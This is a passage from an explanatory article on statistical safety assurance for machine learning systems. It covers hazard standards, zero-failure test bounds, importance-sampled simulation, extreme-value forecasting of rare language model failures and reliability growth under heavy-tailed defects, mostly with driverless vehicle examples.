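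The frequencies have to come from the system's pattern of use, which software engineers call the operational profile, not from its training data. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this profile to estimate the probability that a model misclassifies a random input, which corresponds to Σ fᵢqᵢ. To decide how low that probability must be, the paper starts from a safety target for the whole system and works down to the model with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mishap back to combinations of component failures.

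Similar errors can differ greatly in how likely they are to cause harm. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists unusual stop signs, including tilted ones and ones on the side of a bus. A car that obeys the sign on the bus stops needlessly, while a car that misses a tilted sign at a junction may drive into crossing traffic. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that software that detects unusual inputs could also help separate harmless ones from potentially hazardous ones.

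Suppose 99.9 percent of the cases a system encounters are common and 0.1 percent are rare. The system fails in one in a million common cases, and 1 percent of those failures cause harm. It fails in one in 100 rare cases, and 10 percent of those failures cause harm. All the harms are equally severe.

| Per billion encounters | Common cases | Rare cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 999 million | 1 million | 1 billion |
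| Failures | 999 | 10,000 | 10,999 |
| Harmful failures | about 10 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |

The system succeeds in about 99.999 percent of encounters, but rare cases account for about 91 percent of its failures and 99 percent of the harm. Eliminating every failure in common cases would prevent only about 10 of the 1,010 harmful failures, while halving the failure rate in rare cases would prevent 500.

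In this example, a rare encounter is 100,000 times as likely to end in harm as a common one, because failure is 10,000 times as likely and harm after a failure is 10 times as likely. Common encounters are 999 times as numerous, so rare encounters still cause most of the harm. This result depends on the assumed numbers, which the next table varies one at a time.

| Change | Harm from common cases, per billion encounters | Harm from rare cases, per billion encounters | Rare cases' share of harm |
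|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Common cases fail once in 10,000 | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Common cases fail once in 1,000 | 9,990 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Rare cases fail once in 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Failures in rare cases cause harm once in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Rare cases are one encounter in a million | 10 | 1 | 9% |

An early prototype may look like the third row, failing so often in ordinary traffic that rare cases hardly matter yet. As engineers fix the ordinary failures, rare cases account for a larger share of the remaining failures, even if they cause no more than before. Rare cases also matter less if the system already handles them well, if its errors there are mostly harmless, or if they are rare enough. Severity affects the comparison in the same way. If the common failures happened at highway speed and each did 100 times as much damage as a rare one, the two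 groups would contribute about equally to the total damage.

The share of harm caused by rare cases doesn't alone show whether a system is safe enough. That share is 9 percent in both the third row and the last, but the total is 10,990 harmful failures in one and 11 in the other. A developer also needs good estimates of the failure probabilities, which are especially hard to get for rare cases.

The sum treats encounters as separate events, but in some mishaps they affect one another. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual conditions in the 2010 Flash Crash and created a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Adding up the expected cost of each system's errors separately would not account for such a loop.

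### How much control the software has

It is hard to estimate how often software will fail, so MIL-STD-882E doesn't rely on the risk matrix alone for software. Engineers also assign each software function a control category, which describes how much control the function has over dangerous hardware and what else could prevent a mishap. They combine this category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a criticality index. Functions with an index of 1 need the most analysis and testing.

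| Software control category | What the software does | Index if a mishap could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls the hardware, with no way for anything else to detect a failure and intervene in time | 1 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 |
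| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who can avoid a mishap without it | 3 |

A fifth category covers software with no effect on safety.

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, applied these categories to learned functions for the US Navy. They found that the usual method of assigning a severity, a category and an index works unchanged, because whether a function is learned doesn't matter at that stage. The difficulty comes later, when engineers must do the analysis that the index requires.

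An index of 1 requires analysis of the code itself, including a kind of testing called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a conventional program applies the brakes if an obstacle is near and the car is moving, or if someone presses an emergency button. Testers have to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, and four well-chosen tests are enough to do this. The tests are informative because the program's behaviour follows from the decisions written in its code.

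A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions that run the same way for every image, so it has few branches. Testers could run every branch without learning whether the network detects a kneeling person, because that depends on the values of its parameters. Testing every input isn't practical either. Even a 10-by-10-pixel image, with each pixel black or white, has about 10³⁰ versions, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

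Nagy and colleagues conclude that developers probably can't complete the required work for a learned function with an index of 1. Until better methods exist, they recommend reducing either the severity of the possible mishap or how much control the software has. For a function that could cause a catastrophe, they aim for category 3, which lowers the index to 2 and removes the requirement for code-level analysis.

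In one suggested procedure, engineers first ask whether developers built the function from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the cases it will handle. If either is true, they ask whether conventional code could do the job instead. If it couldn't, they record whether a person or a conventional system can check the function's output. If neither can, they document the function's weaknesses, the source of its training data and whether outsiders will review it.

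Nagy and colleagues developed these recommendations using a fictional system of two walking robots that deliver hazardous packages to one person. A conventional navigation system brings each robot close to the recipient. Then a neural network, trained mostly on synthetic images, takes over and recognises the recipient from the side. Other people nearby look similar, and delivering a package to the wrong person would be a catastrophic mishap.

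Timing also matters because the recipient leaves after the first delivery. If one robot arrives late, its network has to process a scene in which the recipient is absent and several similar people remain. A separate learned function keeps the two robots synchronised, so an error in that function could lead to a dangerous recognition error.

As a safeguard, a person could confirm the recipient's identity before the robot releases the package. The other robot's network would be a much weaker check. The robots are identical, so if both networks learned from the same images, both could mistake the same bystander for the recipient.

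Moving a function into category 3 reduces risk only if the added safeguard catches the model's failures, because the model still fails just as often. A person who has two seconds to approve each delivery, and who sees hundreds of correct ones, may approve the wrong one as well. An index of 2 also still requires design analysis. Nagy and colleagues include among their open questions what design analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how a neural network works.

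### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The ISO 26262 series of standards for cars covers hazards caused by faults such as a failed chip or a programming error. But a network may overlook a kneeling person even when all the hardware and code are working as designed. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

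ISO divides these insufficiencies into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or inadequate specification, such as one that leaves out an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's short range. The division is less clear for a learned component, because its training examples serve as its specification. If the training images don't include a sign, engineers could attribute the resulting failure to either kind.

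The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. ISO's 2021 draft gives the numbers of the two hazardous areas in its clause titles. The examples here use the driverless shuttle from the earlier illustrations.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: tests show that the shuttle stops for people walking across the road in daylight | Area 2: engineers know that it can miss a person kneeling at dusk |
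| **Unknown** | Area 4: it would stop for a person carrying a mattress, but nobody has considered this | Area 3: it would miss a person carrying a large mirror, and nobody has considered this either |

The developer aims to make both hazardous areas small enough. Analysis or testing can reveal an unknown hazardous scenario, which then moves from area 3 to area 2. Engineers can respond by changing the system, restricting its use or handing control to a person. For example, they might improve the shuttle's detector or stop running the shuttle at dusk. If the change works, the scenario moves to area 1 or falls outside the operational design domain.

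Unknown scenarios, like those missing from training data, aren't necessarily rare. A company that has tested only in a desert may know nothing about driving on wet leaves, while engineers may know about a very rare scenario because someone thought of it in a meeting.

ISO asks developers to estimate the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios and compare it with an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre based on traffic statistics. The developer then sets a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, to support the claim that the vehicle meets the criterion. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release, when drivers and passengers may encounter scenarios that the developer never considered.

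Wan's 2025 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, reports that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions. A developer can therefore follow the steps in ISO 21448 and still leave many scenarios in area 3.

The 2022 text is the current edition. According to ISO's project page, a working draft of the next edition, which has the same scope, was started on 3 July 2026.

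### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

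A safety case for the shuttle might begin with the claim that it is acceptably safe on a university campus. A supporting claim could be that it doesn't hit people in the roadway, which would need evidence about people who are kneeling, lying down or partly hidden, and about what the shuttle does when its detector misses one. The argument can't rely on a driver to catch errors, because UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the driving. It must still cover other ways people contribute to safety, such as maintenance.

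The standard doesn't set a driving test that every vehicle must pass. Koopman, who led its development, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product". This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but much depends on the quality of the argument and the people who assess it. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included long lists of prompts to help developers avoid omissions. A prompt about a danger that other engineers have already met can move a scenario out of area 3 before anyone gets hurt.

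*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for vehicles at SAE levels 3 to 5, and that UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 cover what they lack. ISO 21448 does apply to those levels, and a developer can use its scenario analysis as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case.

Smith and colleagues give an example of part of such an argument for an accurate but hazardous output. The developer must show either that the output causes no hazard or that another part of the system blocks it when it crosses the safety threshold. The developer must also show that the training data, the training objective and the tests account for the conditions that make accurate outputs dangerous.

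The claim that the system will block the output depends on an explicit assumption that the system can detect when the output has crossed the threshold. For the car following removed lane markings, that assumption fails if the monitor measures safety by distance to those same markings.

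## Why tests miss rare failures

A test set drawn from the same data collection as the training set lacks the same situations. If neither contains an icy road, the test score doesn't depend on how well the model handles ice. Even when the test set contains a rare scene, failing on it hardly changes the average score.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed calculating an upper limit on a model's true error rate and using it in the hazard analysis of the whole system. The limit is the measured error plus an allowance that depends on the data, the complexity of the model and the required confidence. The calculation assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which must also match the conditions of use. If the limit is too high, Kaindl and Kramer want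 developers to add edge cases and retrain the model, but they admit that this may break the assumption. For deep networks, the limits available in 2020 were orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

### What a test without failures supports

A simpler limit requires only a count of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, its chance of getting through N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This is the formula for the chance that a dataset lacks a situation, applied to failures. Testers can rule out any p for which a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is given by

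(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. They can't claim 1 in 3,000, because a system with that failure rate has a 37 percent chance of no failures in 3,000 trials. One failure in N trials raises the limit from about 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/N.

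The 95 percent confidence level describes the test procedure. If 20 companies each ran 3,000 trials of a system that fails on average once in 1,000, about one of them would see no failures and wrongly conclude that its system fails less often than that.

### How many miles a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

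Less serious outcomes take far less driving to assess because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Lowering the confidence level to 50 percent, which carmakers sometimes use for vehicle components, would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

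The 275 million miles is a minimum, because the test would have to run longer if even one death occurred. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet were as safe as human drivers. The hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. A fleet ten times safer would need ten times as many miles.

A hundred cars was a generous assumption in 2016, when Google had 55 test cars that had covered about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving at the assumed pace would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a company with that many cars on public roads has in effect already released them, and Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could demonstrate safety before release.

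Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because the formula treats every mile as an independent trial. If a car gets through a junction safely, it will probably do so again the next day in similar conditions. If the fleet drives the same routes 100 times and the repeat trips add no new information, the test contains only 2.75 million miles of independent evidence. That supports an upper limit of about 109 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09.

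The software must also stay the same throughout. Kaindl and Kramer note that the safety standard IEC 61508 lets engineers use statistics from past operation only if the software has not changed at all. A company that updates its software monthly would go through 150 versions in 12.5 years. Each version would cover about 1.8 million miles, which by itself could support only an upper limit of about 160 deaths per 100 million miles. Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence if most of the behaviour carries over, but it is hard to say how much. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers must establish safety again after every update, and they knew of no effective solution in practice.

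Finally, the test roads must be representative of the roads customers will drive. Suppose ice covers 1 percent of customers' miles, but the test fleet never drives on ice. If the cars kill one person per million miles on ice, ice alone adds one death per 100 million miles overall, almost as many as human drivers cause in all conditions. The test fleet could still finish its 275 million miles without a death.

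### Testing combinations of conditions

Testers can stage or simulate unusual scenes instead of waiting for them to turn up. They could run all 81 combinations of the four road conditions described earlier, but the 59,049 combinations of ten conditions would be too many for a test track. A covering array is a shorter list of tests in which every pair of values from different conditions occurs at least once.

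The four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 to cover. One scene covers six of them, so at least nine scenes are necessary. Nine are also enough:

| Test | Road surface | Light | Traffic | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Absent | Absent |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Light | In the roadway |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Heavy | On the pavement |
| 4 | Wet | Day | Light | On the pavement |
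| 5 | Wet | Dusk | Heavy | Absent |
| 6 | Wet | Night | Absent | In the roadway |
| 7 | Icy | Day | Heavy | In the roadway |
| 8 | Icy | Dusk | Absent | On the pavement |
| 9 | Icy | Night | Light | Absent |

The saving grows with the number of conditions. About 15 tests can cover every pair of values for ten three-valued conditions.

Covering every pair of conditions works well if a failure depends on only two. If the car fails whenever there is ice at dusk, test 8 will reveal it. But if it fails only when there is also a person in the roadway, all nine tests will miss it, because none of them combines the three. Covering every triple takes 27 tests, one of which would include all three conditions. If the failure also requires heavy traffic, there is still only a one in three chance that those 27 tests include the combination that triggers it.

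Running each scene once can miss intermittent failures. If the car mishandles test 7 one time in 20, a single run has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. The results also don't give a failure rate for real driving, because the list gives an icy road with a person on it the same weight as an empty dry road. Posture isn't one of the four conditions, so the person in the roadway may be standing in every test. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, doubt any claim of coverage because a driving scene can be arranged in so many ways.

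### Simulating dangerous scenes more often

Rare-event simulation makes dangerous scenes more frequent than they are in real traffic, then corrects the result for the change. The usual correction is importance sampling, which gives each simulated drive the weight

w = probability of the drive in real traffic / probability of the drive in the simulation

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 drive in 10,000, and the car under test hits it in 1 of every 10 such cases. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000 drives, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would produce 0.1 crashes on average. If engineers make the car ahead brake hard in half the simulations, they can expect 5,000 such drives and 500 crashes. They then give each crash a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000. The estimated crash rate is 500 × (1/5,000) / 10,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about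 4 percent. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million drives for the same precision.

The small standard error can be misleading because the method reduces the number of tests needed only for the dangers it targets. Suppose the car has a second defect, unrelated to hard braking, that causes another 1 crash in 100,000 drives. The 5,000 simulations without hard braking will probably contain no crash of this kind, so the engineers would estimate half the true crash rate, with the same 4 percent standard error as before.

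O'Kelly and colleagues used software to find dangerous scenes in simulations of a car driving among five others on a 2-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway. They modelled driving behaviour on recordings of real traffic. After each batch of simulations, the software selected the most dangerous 1 percent and made similar scenes more frequent in the next batch. It learned to box in the car under test and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20 percent.

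The targeted simulations produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulations did. Precision improved less consistently. The table shows the estimated rate of dangerous events for two driving systems at the strictest threshold.

| Driving system | Sampling | Simulations | Dangerous events per million, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Ordinary | 100,000 | 20 ± 14 |
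| Lidar only | Targeted | 100,000 | 20 ± 9 |
| Lidar only | Ordinary | 1.3 million | 12 ± 3 |
| Camera and lidar | Ordinary | 50,000 | 113 ± 46 |
| Camera and lidar | Targeted | 50,000 | 59 ± 18 |

For the lidar system, the targeted estimate was as precise as one from about 2.5 times as many ordinary simulations. But the software had first used 500,000 simulations to learn what to target, and using those for ordinary sampling instead would have given a more precise estimate. The camera system needed only 20,000 learning simulations, and its targeted estimate was as precise as one from about six times as many ordinary simulations.

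At a looser threshold for the camera system, targeted sampling gave 190 ± 31 dangerous events per million, while ordinary sampling gave 432 ± 90. The gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is more than chance would usually produce. The targeted simulations may have included too few of some kinds of dangerous scene, as in the example of the second defect.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains. In the simulation, the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, but a neural network decides when one of them should make a dangerous move. To train a network for this kind of task, the researchers discarded the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3 percent of the data in one experiment.

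Researchers tested a simulated car on 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway until the margin of error was 30 percent of the estimated crash rate. This took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but an average of 91,000 in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The adversarial traffic raised the crash rate from about 1 in 6 million tests to 1 in 300, so the crashes were weighted to correct for the increase, and the resulting estimate matched the ordinary rate within the margin of error. At a simulated German roundabout, adversarial traffic cut the number of tests from 8.9 million to 3,760. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the adversarial traffic, but engineers can reuse the traffic once it is trained. Without retraining, it sped up tests of a second driving system about a thousandfold.

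Such a test can produce many crashes and still give a poor estimate of the true crash rate. When Feng and colleagues trained the network only on traffic produced by its own latest version, the network caused more and more crashes, but the weighted result underestimated the true rate. They found the error by comparing the result with 234 million simulations of ordinary traffic. A developer who uses the method to avoid running so many simulations can't make that comparison.

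Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate that remains valid even if the sampling targets the wrong scenes. A share α of the simulations comes from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal conditions, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β,

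failure rate ≤ weighted average of failures + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results. In the braking example, α is about one half and W is 2. With 10,000 simulations and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 0.0017. The limit therefore allows for the second defect, but only by allowing a failure rate about 170 times the estimate. Under this formula, the limit is always higher than the 3/N that an ordinary test of the same size would support if it had no failures.

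The formula is more useful when failures are common enough that random error is the main uncertainty. Dietrich and colleagues tested a cruise control system on a set of starting speeds and distances that engineers would consider safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. The simulated car could brake at only 3, and it crashed in 0.8 percent of cases, mostly near the edge of the set. The targeted method approached this rate faster than ordinary sampling. For a simulated drone that failed in about 1.37 percent of cases, a million simulations gave a limit of 1.38 percent with targeting and 1.43 percent without.

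### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers can measure the probability of a failure that hasn't happened yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures across far more questions than they had tested. For each test question, they measured the probability that an answer would show an unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If the model refuses a question 9,999 times in 10,000, an ordinary test will probably record a pass, but the probability of failure is 0.0001.

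Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. According to extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, log(−log Q(n)) plotted against log n should be roughly a straight line when n is large. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extended it to larger values of n.

The table gives a simplified example. The first two rows come from a test, and the last two are forecasts.

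| Number of questions | Expected failure probability of the riskiest question | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions reduces the size of the exponent by a third. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 questions might therefore fail on the riskiest of 100,000 questions about once in 60 attempts.

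When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous chemicals and biological substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models in that experiment, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

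Many small risks can add up, so the riskiest question isn't the only concern. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful answer, although a model could phrase the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with freely generated answers, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the model would fail on the riskiest question more often than not.

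The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the tests, but language models in public use answer billions. The test questions and later questions also came from the same source, whereas people who want harmful answers change their questions when a model refuses. Jones and colleagues used models from 2024 and didn't test how accurate the forecasts are when the questions change.

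Traffic researchers similarly use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near misses. They measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, then extrapolate from the shortest times to zero, which means a collision. He and colleagues caution that the method's assumptions often don't hold in practice and that errors in the fitted curve can distort the estimates.

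### What a simulation leaves out

He and colleagues want developers to prove that a system's failure rate is below a set threshold, without having to prove it safe in every possible situation. They divide the calculation into four parts:

failure rate in simulation + sampling error + vehicle gap + environment gap < threshold

The vehicle gap is the error in the failure rate caused by differences between the simulated vehicle and the real one. The environment gap is the error caused by differences between the simulated and real surroundings, including traffic and weather.

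Suppose the threshold is 1 failure in a million drives. A vehicle fails 0.2 times per million simulated drives, with a sampling error of 0.1, a vehicle gap of 0.3 and an environment gap of 0.5. The total is 1.1, so the developer can't claim to meet the threshold even though the simulated rate is a fifth of it. Running a thousand times as many simulations would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but the total would still be about 1.0.

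He and colleagues also suggest proving mathematically that the system is safe in some ordinary scenes and testing only the rest. Their analysis shows that this reduces the sampling error but leaves both gaps unchanged. To measure the gaps, they suggest comparing results from simulation and reality, then improving the simulator where the two differ most. They acknowledge that the gaps are hard to calculate, especially for the environment. Their paper is a research plan and doesn't apply the full calculation to a vehicle in use.

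Tests that combine real and simulated parts can remove some of the gap between simulated and real vehicles. Feng and colleagues drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic around it. This replaces the simulated brakes, tyres and steering with real ones. But virtual cars can't reflect sunlight into a real camera, so such a test can't show whether glare from another car would hide a pedestrian.

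The environment gap is particularly difficult for rare situations. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, the certification company where one of Dietrich's co-authors works, says that the Dietrich team's statistical guarantee depends on a realistic simulator and the right assumptions about operating conditions. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise say that their accident probability is meaningful only if developers can estimate what normal traffic is like. Their recordings covered traffic among human drivers, so they couldn't show how people behave around driverless cars.

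If nobody in the recordings kneels on the road, a traffic model based on them may give that scene a probability of zero. Targeted sampling then can't produce the scene unless an engineer adds it. Even if an engineer does, importance sampling gives the scene a weight of zero, because the weight is the assumed real-world probability divided by the simulated one. The estimated crash rate therefore stays the same even if the car hits the kneeling person in every simulation.

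To correct this, the engineer has to guess how often a drive includes a kneeling person, and the scene's contribution to the estimated crash rate is proportional to that guess. If the guess is 1 in 100 million drives but the true figure is 1 in a million, the simulation will underestimate these crashes by a factor of 100, however many drives it includes. Engineers can still learn from the simulated collisions that the car has a defect, even if they can't tell how often it will hurt someone.

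## Why fixing failures one at a time may reduce risk very little

Repairing a defect found in testing prevents only the failures that defect would have caused, so the benefit depends on how many other defects there are and how often each one causes a failure. Testing and repair soon make a vehicle much safer if it has a few frequent defects, but may hardly improve it if it has a vast number of very rare ones, even if every repair works.

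### Two vehicles with the same failure rate

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two hypothetical vehicles for a NASA workshop. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and the vehicles differ only in how many kinds of surprise make up that rate. Each vehicle's developer tests it for a billion miles. Koopman chose that distance by assuming one critical mishap per 100 million miles and driving up to ten times as far, a wider margin than the factor of 3 in the 3/N rule. The last two rows assume that engineers repair each kind of surprise perfectly when it first occurs.

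| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| One particular kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Average occurrences of each kind in the test, without repairs | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that occur at least once | Practically all 100 | About 995 |
| Miles between surprises after the repairs | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

Without repairs, either vehicle would produce about 1,000 surprises during the test. For the vehicle with 100 kinds of surprise, the engineers would see each kind about ten times, and Koopman concludes that with luck they fix all 100 kinds. For the vehicle with 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise is new, so the engineers make about 995 repairs, ten times as many as for the other vehicle, but lengthen the interval between surprises by only 1 percent.

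To cut the failure rate to a tenth, the vehicle with 100 kinds of failure needs about 230 million miles of driving and repair, while the one with 100,000 kinds needs about 230 billion. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, his summary of a position paper, that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it.

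### The failure rate left after repairs

The figures in the table follow from a general formula. Suppose surprises of kind i arrive at random at a rate of λᵢ per mile. The chance that this kind hasn't occurred after T miles is e^(−λᵢT), which is the earlier formula for a situation missing from a dataset, with miles in place of scenes. If it has occurred, engineers have removed it. If it hasn't, it still causes failures at the rate λᵢ. The average failure rate left is therefore

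R(T) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢT)

Suppose a system has 100 kinds of failure, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles, and each kind is permanently fixed after it first occurs. Over a billion miles, the expected number of occurrences of each kind, λᵢT, would be 10 without fixes. The expected failure rate therefore falls to e^(−10), or about 0.005 percent, of its original value. If the same total failure rate is instead spread over 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, λᵢT is only 0.01, and e^(−0.01), or 99 percent, of the original rate remains after a billion miles.

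Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived the same formula for faults in conventional software. They also found a limit that holds whatever the individual rates are. After T miles, engineers have probably removed the frequent faults, and the very rare ones cause few failures. A fault therefore contributes most if it occurs about once in the distance already driven, and its contribution is then 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. N faults together can't contribute more than

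R(T) ≤ N / (eT)

For 100 faults and a billion miles, this bound guarantees an average of no more than one failure per 27 million miles. For 100,000 faults, it guarantees no more than one per 27,000 miles, which is useless because the vehicle started at only one per million miles. Bishop and Bloomfield also considered an infinite number of infinitely small faults, and concluded that testing and repair would not change the failure rate. Koopman's vehicle, with 100,000 kinds of fault, comes close to that limit.

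### How the tail sets the pace of improvement

Both of Koopman's vehicles have surprises of equal frequency, which makes the failure rate fall exponentially once the driving distance is long enough. Real surprises vary in frequency. A common way to model this is to rank them from the most to the least frequent and assume that the rate of the i-th is

λᵢ = c · i^(−α)

where c is the rate of the most frequent kind and α, which must be above 1, sets how quickly the rates fall. This is a power law. After T miles, engineers have mostly removed the kinds that occur more than once in T miles, which are those up to about rank k = (cT)^(1/α). Adding up the rates of the rest gives roughly c · k^(1−α) / (α − 1), and substituting k gives

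R(T) ∝ T^(−(1 − 1/α))

At α = 2 the exponent is one half, so a hundred times as much driving reduces the failure rate by a factor of ten.

| α | Increase in the number of kinds for each tenfold drop in frequency | Reduction in failure rate from 100 times the driving | Driving needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.1 times | 1.5 times | 100 billion times as much |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 1,000 times as much |
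| 2 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times as much |
| 3 | 2.2 times | 22 times | 32 times as much |

Fixing failures one at a time reduces risk slowly when the rarer kinds of failure are numerous enough to make up for their rarity. At α = 1.1, each tenfold drop in frequency brings eight times as many kinds, so each level of rarity contributes almost as much to the failure rate as the one before.

Machine learning researchers have reached the same exponent. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) predicts error exponents of 0.5 and about 0.09 for two artificial datasets, equivalent to α = 2 and α = 1.1 here, and the fitted values were close to both. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the exponent from a general model in which a learner masters situations one by one as it meets them, and notes that earlier work on debugging and repair had already found the mechanism.

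A small change in the exponent can greatly change the number of miles required. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives an example in which the failure rate, weighted by severity, must fall by a factor of 2 million. With an exponent of 0.5, this takes 4 trillion miles, somewhat more than Americans drove in 2013. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes about 10²¹ miles, or about 300 million years of American driving. Both exponents are assumptions, and according to the paper, a real programme may learn faster as it goes on.

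### When failures arrive together

The formula assumes that engineers repair a defect before it causes a second failure. A fleet can break this assumption because all its vehicles run the same software. Suppose 3,000 cars cover 1.8 million miles a day and share a defect that causes a failure once in 100 million miles, which works out to six or seven failures a year. If the failures are spread evenly and a repair takes two weeks, the fleet can expect about 0.25 more failures after the first one before the defect is repaired. If a Halloween costume triggers the defect, all six or seven failures may happen on the same evening.

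In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black give several causes of such clusters. A clock change or leap second reaches every vehicle at once, a blizzard or wildfire affects a whole area, and attackers can exploit the same weakness in many vehicles at a time they choose. The paper compares these clusters to "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a security flaw before a fix exists. Koopman also mentions local triggers, such as road closures for foot races, the chaos of the first day of school, and students who run across a busy road a few minutes before lectures start.

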